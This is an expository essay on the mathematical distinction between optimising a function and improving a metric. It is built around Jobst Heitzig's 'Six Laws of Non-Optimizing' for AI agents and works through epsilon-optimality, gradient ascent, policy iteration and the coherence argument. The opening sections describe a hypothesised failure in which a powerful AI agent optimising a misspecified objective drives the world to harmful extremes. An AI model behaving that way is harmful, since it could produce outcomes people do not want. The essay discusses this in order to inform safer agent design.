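# Optimising a function versus improving a metric, and what the difference means for agent design

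## What is the difference between optimising a function and improving a metric?

In mathematics, optimising a function means looking for the point at which it takes its largest or smallest value. Improving a metric only means getting a better value than before. People often treat the two as the same in everyday speech, and in much technical writing. The difference matters to artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who suspect that building a system to reach the highest possible score makes it dangerous, almost regardless of what the score measures.

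Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, distinguishes optimising a function from improving a metric in a research agenda for AI agents, last updated in April 2024. In a footnote to the first of the agenda's "Six Laws of Non-Optimizing", he defines "optimize" as a strictly mathematical activity, "aiming to find an exact or approximate, local or global maximum or minimum" of a given function. He uses "improve" for a mere gain on a metric. When readers pressed him on that term, he defined it formally. Replacing a state s with a state s′ is an improvement with respect to a metric r if r(s′) > r(s), with no further condition.

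Heitzig cares about this because a powerful AI agent that optimises for an objective could bring about a state of very low welfare, which nobody wants, unless the objective matches welfare almost perfectly. He thinks people cannot specify welfare that accurately, since theorists still disagree about it after centuries of trying, and ordinary people disagree even more. He also thinks highly capable agents will arrive soon enough and will have power, either because someone gives it to them or because they can take it. He doubts that anyone can prevent this, or would always want to. He therefore concludes that no powerful AI agent should optimise for any objective. He considers this necessary for safety but far from sufficient, since an agent that optimises nothing can still do great harm if it has enough power, so he also wants no agent, human or artificial, to acquire too much power.

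The argument depends mostly on the claim about welfare. SatisfIA, the research project that took up the agenda's work on non-optimising agents, defends this claim more fully. There may be no moral truths on which everyone could agree. Humanity's record of trying to agree on shared values gives little hope of success in time. Even if we had a correct account of welfare, we might not be able to translate it into something a computer can evaluate. And even with a correct, computable formula, engineers might be unable to verify that the agent follows it. These last two problems would remain even if philosophers resolved the moral questions.

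An obvious way out is to let the agent learn what people want instead of writing it down. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, discuss one such proposal, the "assistance game", in which the agent starts out unsure of a person's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the person wants them) and learns it through interaction. They object that this requires a true utility function to exist and the agent to be able to identify it. Someone who accepts both assumptions can reject Heitzig's premise about welfare and with it the case for a ban. Even if both assumptions are rejected, the argument is precautionary, because it rules out every powerful optimiser on the grounds that a misdirected one *can* produce a disaster.

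The six laws put the conclusion first. Heitzig modelled them loosely on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and each one applies only within the limits set by those above it. In paraphrase:

1. Never attempt to optimise your behaviour with regard to any metric. In particular, do not try to become as powerful as possible.
2. Do not cause suffering or other harm.
3. Prevent other agents from breaking the first two laws.
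4. Do what the people with a stake in your behaviour would collectively decide you should do.
5. Cooperate with other agents.
6. Protect and improve yourself.

The first law forbids any attempt to optimise behaviour on any metric, while the sixth tells the agent to improve itself. If the two verbs meant the same thing, the first law would cancel half of the sixth, because the sixth applies only where the first allows. The footnote is meant to prevent this. Heitzig says he has not tried to formalise the laws or define their terms precisely and uses them as a rough guide to his work, so it would be unfair to read them like a statute. He does present the definition of "optimize" as strict, however, and it can be tested.

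### The concepts the definition needs

A function assigns exactly one output to each input. The functions that matter here return a number, or score. The feasible set contains the inputs that a person or machine may choose from, and the objective function is the one an optimiser tries to maximise or minimise. The maximum is the largest score the function takes on the feasible set, and the argmax is the input, or set of inputs, that gives that score. Minimising f is equivalent to maximising −f, so minima need no separate treatment. A metric is any measured quantity, and more of it is not necessarily better.

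SatisfIA uses "agent" broadly to mean a machine that receives observations, chooses actions using a decision algorithm, and carries them out. Such an agent need not have a goal of its own. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it chooses in each situation, or the probabilities with which it chooses among several. The expected value of a quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

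A Markov decision process is a model of decisions made in steps. It consists of states, the actions the agent can take in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each next state, which depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a delivery robot works for two rounds on one battery. In each round it can drive fast and deliver three parcels, with an even chance of emptying the battery, or drive slowly and deliver two, with no such risk. With an empty battery it delivers nothing. There are four policies that involve no coin-tossing by the robot:

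| Policy | Expected parcels |
|---|---|
| Slow, then slow | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Fast, then slow | 3 + ½ × 2 = 4 |
| Fast, then fast | 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 |
| Slow, then fast | 2 + 3 = 5 |

Here the function's input is a whole policy, and its output is the expected number of parcels. An engineer who switches the robot from always driving slowly to always driving fast has improved the metric from 4 to 4.5, while one who works out the table and picks the last row has optimised the function.

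The model itself does not require the robot to do either. Researchers usually attach a reward to each step and look for the policy with the highest expected total, but this is a convention for using the model. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), which came out of the same line of work as the agenda, keeps the Markov decision process and replaces the reward with a set of acceptable values for the expected total.

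### Exact and approximate, global and local

Heitzig's footnote covers four kinds of maximum, and each has a standard definition. A feasible point x* is an exact global maximum of f if f(x*) ≥ f(x) for every feasible x. It is an exact local maximum if the same inequality holds for every feasible x in some neighbourhood of x*, which for real numbers means within some distance R > 0 of x*. Course notes from Purdue University define global and local minimisers the same way, with the inequality reversed.

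Approximate maxima need one more idea. The supremum of f is the smallest number that no value of f exceeds. For a chosen tolerance ε ≥ 0, a feasible point x is ε-optimal if

f(x) ≥ sup f − ε.

For f(x) = x(10 − x) on the interval from 0 to 10, completing the square gives f(x) = 25 − (x − 5)². The squared term is never negative, so the largest value is 25, at x = 5. Moving from x = 2 to x = 3 raises the value from 16 to 21, an improvement of 5 that is still 4 short of the maximum. With a tolerance of 1, a point is ε-optimal if (x − 5)² ≤ 1, which means every x from 4 to 6.

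Two evaluations of f are enough to establish the improvement. Establishing the maximum requires a claim about every point in the interval, which is easy to prove here only because we can use algebra. If we can evaluate a function but don't know its formula, no list of tried points on a continuous interval can prove that a better one doesn't lie between them.

Practical algorithms usually compute only suboptimal solutions, as eCampusOntario notes in its teaching material on optimisation. This is one reason "approximate" belongs in the definition. If the definition covered only exact maxima, hardly any optimisation software would meet it.

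The other reason is that an exact maximum may not exist. Let f(x) = x on the interval from 0 up to but not including 1. For any x in the interval, the point halfway between x and 1 scores higher, so there is no global or local maximum, and the argmax is empty. The supremum is still 1, and every x from 0.99 upwards is optimal to within 0.01, so an agent can sensibly aim for an approximate maximum. If x can be any positive number, there is no approximate maximum either, because the values have no finite upper bound to approach. The instruction "as many as possible" has the same problem unless something in the world sets a limit.

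Skaf and Boyd (2010), in *Techniques for exploring the suboptimal set*, studied how large the set of ε-optimal points is for convex problems, in which every local minimum is also global. The set can only grow as ε grows. For smooth problems without constraints, its width grows roughly with the square root of ε, so it is already fairly wide when ε is small. For the parabola, reducing the tolerance from 1 to 0.01 shrinks the range of acceptable points only to a tenth of its earlier width, from 4.9 to 5.1.

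In one numerical example, Skaf and Boyd generated 100 random linear equations in 30 unknowns and chose the unknowns to make the largest error as small as possible. They then measured how much each unknown could vary while the result stayed within 1 per cent of the best. Each unknown's range was between 0.57 and 13.5 times the size of its optimal value, with an average of 2.5 times. Many of the unknowns could even change sign. Nearly optimal solutions therefore have similar scores but may look very different. Two agents that optimise the same function to within the same tolerance could likewise behave quite differently.

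Local maxima are easiest to see with a handful of separate options. In a row of six options that score 3, 7, 5, 2, 9 and 4, an agent can compare each option only with its immediate neighbours. The second option, with 7, is a local maximum because it beats the 3 and the 5 on either side. The fifth, with 9, is also a local maximum, and it is the global maximum because it has the highest score in the row. An agent that starts at the first option and moves only when a neighbour scores higher will stop at the second, two points below the best, and cannot tell that a better option exists. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Local Search for Optimization*, lists this as the extra difficulty of using local search to optimise, since one can seldom tell whether the best option found is the best there is. The same difficulty arises in much larger problems.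 Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give the training of neural networks as an example of a problem that local methods can handle, and they warn that such methods provide no information about how far the result is from optimal.

### What the word "aiming" has to carry

As a description of results, the definition rules out nothing in particular, because it does not specify which tolerance to use. If ε is 25, every point of the parabola is an approximate maximum, including the two ends, where the value is zero. A tolerance of 7 admits all six options. Skaf and Boyd face a similar vagueness when they sort problems by whether the set of near-optimal points is small or large, and they acknowledge that the labels depend on ε and on what one means by small.

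"Local" has the same weakness, at least for separate options. On the real line, the definition requires only that some distance R exist, so nobody has to pick one, but with six options in a row, somebody has to decide which count as neighbours. If the agent can look three places ahead, the second option is compared with the fifth and is no longer a local maximum. If the agent can see only its current option, all six are trivially local maxima. Rearranging the row as 3, 5, 7, 9, 4, 2, without changing any score, leaves only one local maximum under the original rule.

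So a critic could describe almost any point where an agent stops as an approximate or local maximum of some function. Heitzig's definition avoids this problem because it depends on what the agent is *aiming* to find, rather than where it ends up, and the function has to be given before the aiming starts.

On this reading, improvement is a fact about two values, while optimisation is an activity with a target. Either can occur without the other, so optimising is not a stronger form of improving. An agent that picks a number at random and happens to land on 5 has reached the maximum of the parabola without optimising. An agent can also optimise without improving. Suppose it searches for the maximum by a standard method, moving uphill by an amount proportional to the slope, but its step size is badly chosen, so each move equals the slope. The slope of f at x is 10 − 2x. At x = 2 the slope is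 6, so the agent moves to 8, where the slope is −6 and it moves back to 2. Both points score 16. If left alone, the agent will alternate between them for ever, optimising in Heitzig's sense but never improving.

Changing the problem can sometimes reveal what an agent is aiming at. Suppose one agent accepts any point within 1 of the parabola's maximum, and another accepts any point scoring at least 24. On the interval from 0 to 10, both accept exactly the points from 4 to 6. If we double the function, the maximum becomes 50, so the first agent must find a point scoring at least 49, while the second can still stop at 24. If we instead keep the original parabola and shrink the interval to 0 to 3, where the highest score is 21, the first agent accepts any score from 20 up and the second finds nothing it can accept. Only the first agent's target moves with the maximum. That seems a fair reading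 of what "aiming" at an approximate maximum involves, although Heitzig does not spell it out, and it assumes that we can vary the problem and watch what the agent does. People who use the word "optimiser" disagree about whether behaviour alone could ever settle what an agent is aiming at, or whether one must look at how it decides.

Many writers do not make this distinction. A firm that "optimises" its website has usually made it faster or easier to use, without aiming for a particular maximum. Specialists sometimes use the two words interchangeably too. In the abstract of their paper, Skaf and Boyd say that a designer with many near-optimal designs to choose from can use the freedom to "improve a secondary objective", and in the body they say the same designer may consider "optimizing a secondary objective". The choice of verb does not affect their mathematics, but it would matter a great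 deal for an agent under Heitzig's first law.

### How far the first law reaches

The law is very broad if read literally. A reader asked Heitzig whether an AI system that obeyed it would have to refuse to find the cheapest flight from London to New York, since that flight is the minimum of a function. Heitzig replied that asking for the cheapest flight might be safe, as long as nobody then books it automatically without considering whether they would want to board the cheapest aircraft. He is mostly concerned with agents that do more than print text on a screen. The law's wording partly supports his reply, because it forbids attempts to optimise one's *behaviour*, and a search that only informs a later decision does not necessarily do that. But an agent that runs such a search and always acts on the answer has optimised its behaviour in two steps.

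SatisfIA's hypothesis is narrower. It holds that designers should not let an agent maximise any function *of the state or trajectory of the world*, where a trajectory is the sequence of states the world passes through. The project still allows the agent's decision procedure to optimise other functions. Its example is the constrained maximisation of entropy, a measure of how random a set of probabilities is, which depends on the agent's own policy and not on how the world turns out. This is optimisation in the full sense defined in the footnote, but SatisfIA permits it because the project sees the danger as coming from pushing the world towards an extreme.

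Heitzig's more recent work departs further from the wording of the first law. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives the agent the objective to "softly maximize" a metric of the state of the world, namely humans' long-term power to attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham measure this power in bits, so a person who can choose with certainty between two goals has one bit and a person who can choose among four has two. The agent estimates how much long-term human power each possible action would lead to, then picks an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely.

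A parameter β, which Heitzig and Potham call the degree of maximisation, sets how strongly the agent favours actions that score higher on the metric. If one action leads to one more bit than another, the agent favours it by odds of 2^β to 1. The odds are 2 to 1 when β = 1 and 1,024 to 1 when β = 10, and as β grows without limit the agent takes the best action every time. Heitzig and Potham advise against going that far because their model of the world may contain errors and their metric will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, which full maximisation might then drive to undesirable extremes. The same worry arose earlier about welfare, and it now applies to a metric that Heitzig designed himself. In 2024 his answer was to ban optimising any metric. By 2026 he and Potham had replaced the ban with a parameter, and they offer no threshold for β above which soft maximisation would break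 the first law.

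## When does repeated improvement become optimisation?

An agent can improve a metric forever without converging to its maximum. Take f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 2, start at x = 0, and add 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, halving the step each time. Every step raises the score. After n steps the agent is at 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The maximum is at 2. The point 1 isn't even a local maximum, because every point just above it scores higher.

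Small gains don't show that the agent is near the maximum. The seventh step adds less than 0.01, and someone who concluded from this that little was left to gain would stop at about 0.992, less than half the maximum. If the first step had been 1 instead of 1/2, with the same halving afterwards, the agent would have approached 2. Scores that keep rising under a fixed ceiling always converge, but here the limit depends on the step sizes, which have nothing to do with f.

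### Rules that cannot stall

With finitely many options, the steps cannot keep shrinking forever. Suppose an agent moves to a higher-scoring neighbour whenever one exists. Its score rises with every move, so it can never return to an option it has left, and with N options it makes at most N − 1 moves. It stops only at a local maximum, an option with no higher-scoring neighbour.

The local maximum an agent reaches may depend on details that the rule leaves open. In a row of six options that score 3, 7, 5, 2, 9 and 4, an agent that starts on the 2 has a better neighbour on each side. It stops on the 9 if it moves right, but if it moves left it passes through the 5 and stops on the 7. If every option counted as a neighbour of every other, the agent could stop only on the 9.

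On a continuous interval, requiring a minimum gain can turn repeated improvement into approximate optimisation. Suppose the agent moves only to points that score at least δ more than its present one, and keeps moving as long as such a point exists anywhere in the feasible set. If f has a finite supremum, the agent makes at most (sup f − f(x₀))/δ moves from its starting point x₀. It stops when no feasible point scores at least δ more, which makes its final point an approximate maximum with tolerance δ. For f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 2 and δ = 0.1, it needs at most 20 moves and ends within 0.1 of the maximum.

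This rule is stated only in terms of improvement, but it guarantees an approximate global maximum. The last step is the hard one, because the agent must establish that no point in the whole interval is better by 0.1.

### Gradient ascent

An agent that can measure slopes does not need to search the whole feasible set at each step. The gradient of f at x, written ∇f(x), lists the slopes of f in each coordinate direction and points the way f rises fastest. Suppose f is defined on the whole space and its gradient changes gradually, so that for some constant L > 0 and any two points x and y

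‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖,

where the double bars denote length. Gradient ascent with step 1/L moves from x to x + ∇f(x)/L.

The limit on how fast the gradient changes also limits how far f can fall below its tangent:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) − (L/2)‖y − x‖².

Substituting the new point for y makes the middle term ‖∇f(x)‖²/L and the last term half of that, so each step improves f by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L).

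The gains cannot add up to more than sup f − f(x₀). If f is bounded above, this limit is finite, so the squared gradient lengths also have a finite sum. Since they are never negative, they must shrink to zero, and so must the gradient. In the opening example, the steps shrank even though the slope was 1 everywhere. The steps of gradient ascent are proportional to the slope, so they become small only where f is nearly flat.

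For the parabola f(x) = x(10 − x), the slope is 10 − 2x and L = 2. From x = 2, where the slope is 6, a step of 6/2 = 3 takes the agent to the maximum at x = 5. The gain is 9, which equals the guaranteed minimum of 36/4. With steps twice as long, like those of the earlier agent that alternates between two points, the guaranteed gain is zero.

The gradient can be zero at a point that is not a maximum, such as the bottom of a valley, and an agent that starts exactly there never moves. Concavity rules out such points. A smooth function is concave if it never rises above any of its tangents, that is, if f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) for all x and y. If the gradient is zero at x, this becomes f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y, so x is a global maximum.

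Gradient ascent may only approach such a point, so we also need to show that the agent's score approaches the maximum. Let x* be a global maximum and g the gradient at the agent's position x. By concavity, f(x*) − f(x) is at most ‖g‖ times the distance from x to x*. That distance never grows, because one step changes its square by ‖g‖²/L² − (2/L) g·(x* − x), which is zero or negative. This follows because concavity makes g·(x* − x) at least f(x*) − f(x), which is at least the gain from the next step and so at least ‖g‖²/(2L). As the gradient shrinks to zero, the gap between the agent's score and the maximum therefore does too. The functions that engineers use to train neural networks generally lack the concavity this argument requires.

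### When moving has a cost

So far the agent has been free to move whenever it finds something better. In *"Worthwhile-to-move" behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes* (2009), Attouch and Soubeyran study agents for whom each move has a cost. The agent, which may be a person, a group or a problem-solving procedure, does not know the payoffs of other states until it explores around its present one. It moves only if the advantage of moving covers at least a set share of the cost. The advantage is the gain per unit of time multiplied by the time the agent will spend in the new state. If a new routine costs 30 units to adopt and yields one more unit per day, an agent that counts the full cost adopts it only if it expects to keep it for at least 30 days, while an agent that counts half the cost adopts it only if it expects to keep it for at least 15.

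In the simplest version the cost grows in proportion to the distance d, and a move from x to y is worthwhile if

g(y) − g(x) ≥ θ d(x, y),

where g is the payoff and θ > 0 combines the cost with the other settings. If g is bounded above, the same summing argument applies. The total distance the agent travels is at most the total possible gain divided by θ, so its steps must shrink and, in a space without gaps, its position converges. On the parabola, an agent that starts at 2 with θ = 2 can travel at most 9/2 = 4.5.

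Convergence alone would still allow the failure in the opening example. Attouch and Soubeyran therefore consider agents who "improve enough", meaning that each step captures at least a fixed fraction of the largest gain that worthwhile moves offer. On f(x) = x, with θ below 1 so that every upward move is worthwhile, an agent that must capture half of the available gain goes from 0 to at least 1, then to at least 1.5, then to at least 1.75, and approaches 2. The opening example breaks this rule because its steps capture a quarter of the available gain, then a sixth, then a tenth, and the fraction keeps falling towards zero.

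An agent that improves enough converges to a rest point, a state from which no move is worthwhile, provided that g never drops suddenly at a limit. The rest point need not be even a local maximum. On the parabola, moving from x up to y gains 10 − x − y per unit of distance. At x = 4 this is less than 2 for every higher y, so an agent with θ = 2 stays there with a score of 24, although 5 would give it 25. Every point from 4 to 6 is a rest point for this agent, but only 5 is a local maximum. With θ = 6, an agent that starts at 2 never moves and keeps its score of 16, whereas a hill climber with no penalty for moving would reach 25. Attouch and Soubeyran suggest habits and routines as everyday rest points, but their results are mathematical and do not establish how often people's habits fit the model.

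The result depends on the form of the cost. If the cost grows with the square of the distance, a small enough move up a smooth slope always gains more than it costs. Attouch and Soubeyran analyse an agent that looks within a fixed radius and picks the point with the highest payoff net of this moving cost. On the parabola with θ = 1, that point is halfway between the agent's position and 5, provided the radius is large enough to include it. An agent starting from 2 then moves to 3.5, 4.25, 4.625 and so on, approaching the maximum. Its steps halve each time, as in the opening example, but here they shrink because the distance to the maximum does. More generally, Attouch and Soubeyran prove that the agent converges to a critical point if g is smooth, bounded above and quasi-concave (single-peaked). At a critical point, the slope is zero or only the boundary prevents further gains.

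The agent stuck at 4 is also at a maximum, but of a different function. A rest point x* maximises g(y) − θ d(x*, y), the payoff minus the cost of getting to y from x*. Because this function depends on where the agent stops, nobody could have written it down beforehand, so it cannot be the given function that Heitzig's definition of optimising requires. The agent with squared costs is a harder case, because at each step it maximises a function that is fixed before the step begins.

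### Improving a policy

When decisions are made in steps, repeated improvement can guarantee a global optimum even without concavity. Suppose an agent discounts the future by a factor of 0.9, so that a reward n steps ahead is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ. A reward of r at every step forever is then worth r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r. In state A, the agent can stay and receive a reward of 1, or move to state B and receive no reward at that step. State B gives a reward of 2 at every step forever, so being in B is worth 20.

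If the agent's policy is to stay in A, being in A is worth 10. If its policy is to go, being in A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, so going is an improvement. Under the new policy, staying for one more step and then going would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, which is less than 18. No further change helps, so the policy is optimal after a single improvement. An agent that compared only immediate rewards would have stayed, because staying earns 1 and going earns 0.

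The general result is the policy improvement theorem. Let v_π(s) be the expected discounted total from state s under policy π, and let q_π(s, a) be the total from taking action a once and following π afterwards. If a second policy π′ satisfies

q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ v_π(s) in every state s,

then v_π′(s) ≥ v_π(s) in every state s. If the first inequality is strict in some state, so is the second in that state.

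By assumption, following π′ for one step and then π is no worse than following π throughout. Following π′ for a second step is no worse either, because the same assumption holds in the next state. The argument extends to any number of steps, and discounting makes rewards after many steps count for almost nothing, so following π′ throughout is also no worse than following π.

Conversely, if no change of action in a single state would improve π, meaning that no action in any state has q_π(s, a) > v_π(s), then no other policy gives a higher total from any state, and π is optimal. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so an agent that keeps making strict improvements must reach an optimal one. It can choose any better action at each step, not necessarily the best.

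In *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, Howard (1960) turned this into a method called policy iteration, which alternates between computing the value of the current policy in every state and using those values to find better actions. Many students now learn the theorem from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. Flemming (2024), in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*, gives proofs that the book omits and states some of its theorems more precisely.

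Howard (2002) recalls that the idea came out of his work on the catalogue business of the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company. A model of the business predicted that the best policy would raise profitability by a few per cent, or several million dollars a year, and results from a closely monitored group of customers, and later from all customers, confirmed this. He had used value iteration, which starts with rough estimates of what each state is worth and updates them repeatedly. He suspected that one could go directly to the best policy, and he took about six months to find out how. He could not describe the original problem in print at the time because the work was proprietary.

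In the two-state example, if value iteration starts with estimates of zero, going already looks better than staying by the third update, but after ten updates the estimate for B is still only about 13, and it never quite reaches 20. Policy iteration computes the 20 exactly and needs only one change of policy. *On the Convergence of Policy Iteration in Stationary Dynamic Programming* explains this speed by showing that policy iteration is equivalent to a version of Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly replacing a curve with its tangent. Here the equation is the one that an optimal policy's values must satisfy. So although each round only improves the policy, the method as a whole searches for an optimum.

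The guarantee requires the agent to consider changes in every state, including states it never visits. Suppose that B pays 2 only if the agent works there and nothing if it idles. There are now four policies:

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A, idle in B | 10 | 0 |
| Stay in A, work in B | 10 | 20 |
| Go from A, idle in B | 0 | 0 |
| Go from A, work in B | 18 | 20 |

An agent in A that starts with the first policy has no reason to go to B, because B is worth nothing under that policy. If it improves its behaviour only in states it actually reaches, it never learns to work in B and stays at 10. Policy iteration over both states first changes idling in B to working and then, since B is now worth 20, changes staying in A to going to B.

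In *On-Line Policy Iteration for Infinite Horizon Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas (2021) studies a method that improves the policy only in states the system encounters while running. He proves that it converges in finitely many stages to "a type of locally optimal policy". The method uses the usual improvement rule, but the result is weaker because the rule is applied to fewer states.

### Improvement on several metrics

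Policy iteration compares policies on several metrics at once, one for each state. In the table, moving from the first policy to the second leaves the value in A unchanged and raises the value in B. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes no metric worse and at least one better. An agent that looked only at the value in A would see no gain from that change and would miss this step towards 18.

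In Markov decision processes of this kind, some policy is always at least as good as every other in every state. Most choices between several metrics have no option that is at least as good as the others on every metric. Suppose the options score (3, 3), (4, 3) and (2, 9) on two metrics. An agent that accepts only Pareto improvements can move from the first to the second, but then it stops, because (2, 9) is better on the second metric and worse on the first. An agent that starts at (2, 9) also stays there. The option an agent ends up with therefore depends on where it starts, even though no Pareto improvement remains in either case.

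The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls an option *maximal* if no other available option is better, and *optimal*, or best, if it is at least as good as every other available option. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal when some pairs of options have no ranking. Here (4, 3) and (2, 9) are both maximal, but neither is optimal because neither is at least as good as the other.

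Sen uses "maximising" to mean choosing a maximal option, which is looser than seeking the largest value of a given function. He thinks people often have to settle for this because they may have to choose before they have finished judging the options. His example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot decide between two haystacks. If the donkey cannot rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal. Starving is worse than either, so the donkey should eat from one of them rather than wait for an optimal option that may never exist.

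Treating unranked options as ties does not turn maximal choice back into ordinary optimisation. In the example, (3, 3) would tie with (2, 9), which would tie with (4, 3). A single score would then have to rate (3, 3) and (4, 3) equally, but (4, 3) is strictly better. Giving the metrics weights that add up to 1 does produce a score. (4, 3) comes out best if the first metric has more than three quarters of the weight, and (2, 9) does if it has less. The weights add a judgement that the two metrics did not contain. Until someone supplies that judgement, an agent can make Pareto improvements but has no single function to optimise.

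### When to stop and where to look

After switching the delivery robot from always driving slowly to always driving fast, the engineer was one round of policy improvement away from the best policy. That round would have been the same kind of step as the switch. If the task was only to improve the metric, the engineer could stop after the switch, but optimising meant continuing until no better policy was left.

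This suggests that an improver and an optimiser differ in their stopping rules. An improver can stop based on how far it has come from its starting point, for instance after any gain or on reaching a level set in advance. An optimiser has to compare its current result with the alternatives and stop when it finds none better, or none better by more than its tolerance. A machine that runs out of time before reaching that point was still optimising if it would have continued with more time.

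The other difference is which options the agent searches. An agent that stops when nothing better is available ends at the 7 or the 9 in the row of six, and at 10 or 18 in the two-state problem, depending on which options it considers. With only two options, the distinction nearly disappears, because moving to the better one both improves the result and reaches the global maximum.

Under Heitzig's sixth law, an agent should improve itself, but his formal definition of improvement covers a single replacement and does not specify how often the agent may repeat it. An agent that improves itself whenever it finds a way to do so will stop only at a local maximum, where no better version of itself is within reach. The first law forbids aiming for such a maximum. To keep the two laws compatible, a designer would have to give the agent some other reason to stop, such as reaching a level of performance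 that counts as enough.

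## Does an agent optimise because of how it behaves or because of how it decides?

An agent that stops once it has done enough still takes one action rather than another, and someone can always write down a function that its choices maximise. Let P be a deterministic program that receives an input x and returns an output P(x). Define

f(x, y) = 1 if y = P(x), and 0 otherwise.

For every input, P outputs the argmax of f. This holds for a program that plays chess well and for one that always resigns on the first move. It also holds for agents that choose at random, if y is a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action.

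The construction also works for sequential decisions. For any policy π in a Markov decision process, we can define a reward of 1 when the agent takes the action π prescribes and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, following π forever has a value of 10 from every state, while deviating once and then returning to π gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Changing the action in any single state therefore doesn't improve π, so π is optimal for this reward.

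Heitzig raised the construction himself when readers of his agenda doubted that an agent could avoid optimising, and he called it a mathematical triviality. He uses "maximisation" to mean starting with a function, searching for its maximum, and only then learning where that maximum is. In this construction, the program comes before f. P gives the same outputs as a second program that does search for the maximum of f, but Heitzig denies that this makes P a maximiser.

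We must already know what P does with a new input to fill in f for it, so f can't predict P's behaviour there. It also can't predict what P will do when the options change. Suppose the delivery robot picks its policy by comparing expected parcels, and a fault rules out the best one, slow then fast. Anyone who knows this can predict that the robot will switch to driving fast twice, the best remaining policy at 4.5 expected parcels. The as-if function gives 0 to all three remaining policies, so it can't predict which one the robot will pick.

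SatisfIA defines a maximiser by how it decides. The agent's decision algorithm must take an objective function, then use an optimisation algorithm to find the action with the highest predicted expected value, at least approximately, and then output that action. The project calls the use of an optimisation algorithm crucial, because without that condition every agent would be a maximiser. Heitzig's footnote includes local maxima, but SatisfIA's definition is narrower and requires the optimisation algorithm to look for the global maximum.

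A criterion based on how an agent decides leaves loopholes. The agent could have another agent do the maximising and then act on the answer. The SatisfIA project acknowledges this but for now leaves a rule against causing others to maximise outside its scope. An engineer could also do the maximising in advance and store the result. A program that takes the formula of a parabola and works out where the slope is zero is optimising, but one that only prints "5" is not, even if 5 is the right answer. Heitzig's reply to his readers partly covers maximising in advance, because he objects to behaviour chosen by maximising an objective function, whether the agent or its *learning algorithm* does the maximising.

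### The coherence argument

One reader gave Heitzig a stronger reason to think that every competent agent optimises. The reader argued that an agent that refuses to trade in circles at a loss has a goal that a utility function can describe, and that the idea of an agent that optimises nothing is therefore incoherent.

Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay £1 for each swap to a drink it prefers. Starting with coffee, it pays for tea, then for cocoa, then for coffee. It now has the drink it started with and is £3 poorer. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a similar loss. An agent that gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. It spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather.

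John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved the theorem behind the argument. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each outcome with some probability, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
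- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

If all four hold, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M.

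This function can predict choices that nobody has observed. Give tea a utility of 1 and cocoa 0, and suppose the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed coffee and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of tea and a 30 per cent chance of cocoa. Coffee then has a utility of 0.7, so the agent prefers an 80 per cent chance of tea and a 20 per cent chance of cocoa to a guaranteed coffee, and prefers a guaranteed coffee to a coin toss between tea and cocoa. The theorem describes the agent's preferences but not how it decides. An agent that met all four conditions out of habit, without computing a utility, would be an as-if maximiser.

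The reader who had raised the coherence argument also passed on a researcher's view that humans have a utility function but follow it imperfectly. Heitzig asked what "have" meant. It could mean that someone could in principle measure the value of a person's life, or that people's brains contain an evaluation function that they imperfectly maximise, and he wanted evidence for either claim. It could also mean only that an observer can interpret people's behaviour as imperfect maximisation, which is how economists defend modelling people as rational.

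Heitzig also doubted that people who break the conditions lose money, because losing it would require them to act on their preferences every time. The tea drinker can notice the £3 loss after one lap and refuse to trade again. A reader replied that a highly competent agent would never let anyone exploit it without limit. That seems right, but the agent can protect itself by refusing trades, which does not require a consistent ranking of drinks.

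Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has criticised the argument for leaving open what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is a complete history of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function, namely one that gives 1 to histories in which the agent follows its policy and 0 to all others. The coherence argument then proves no more than the as-if construction did. Even the circular trader is coherent if it values swapping drinks more than money. A defender can reply that the outcomes should be things like the drink and the money the agent ends up with, in which case the circular trades are a plain loss. People do mostly build agents to obtain such results, but the defender is still assuming that the agent cares about them, which the theorem does not prove.

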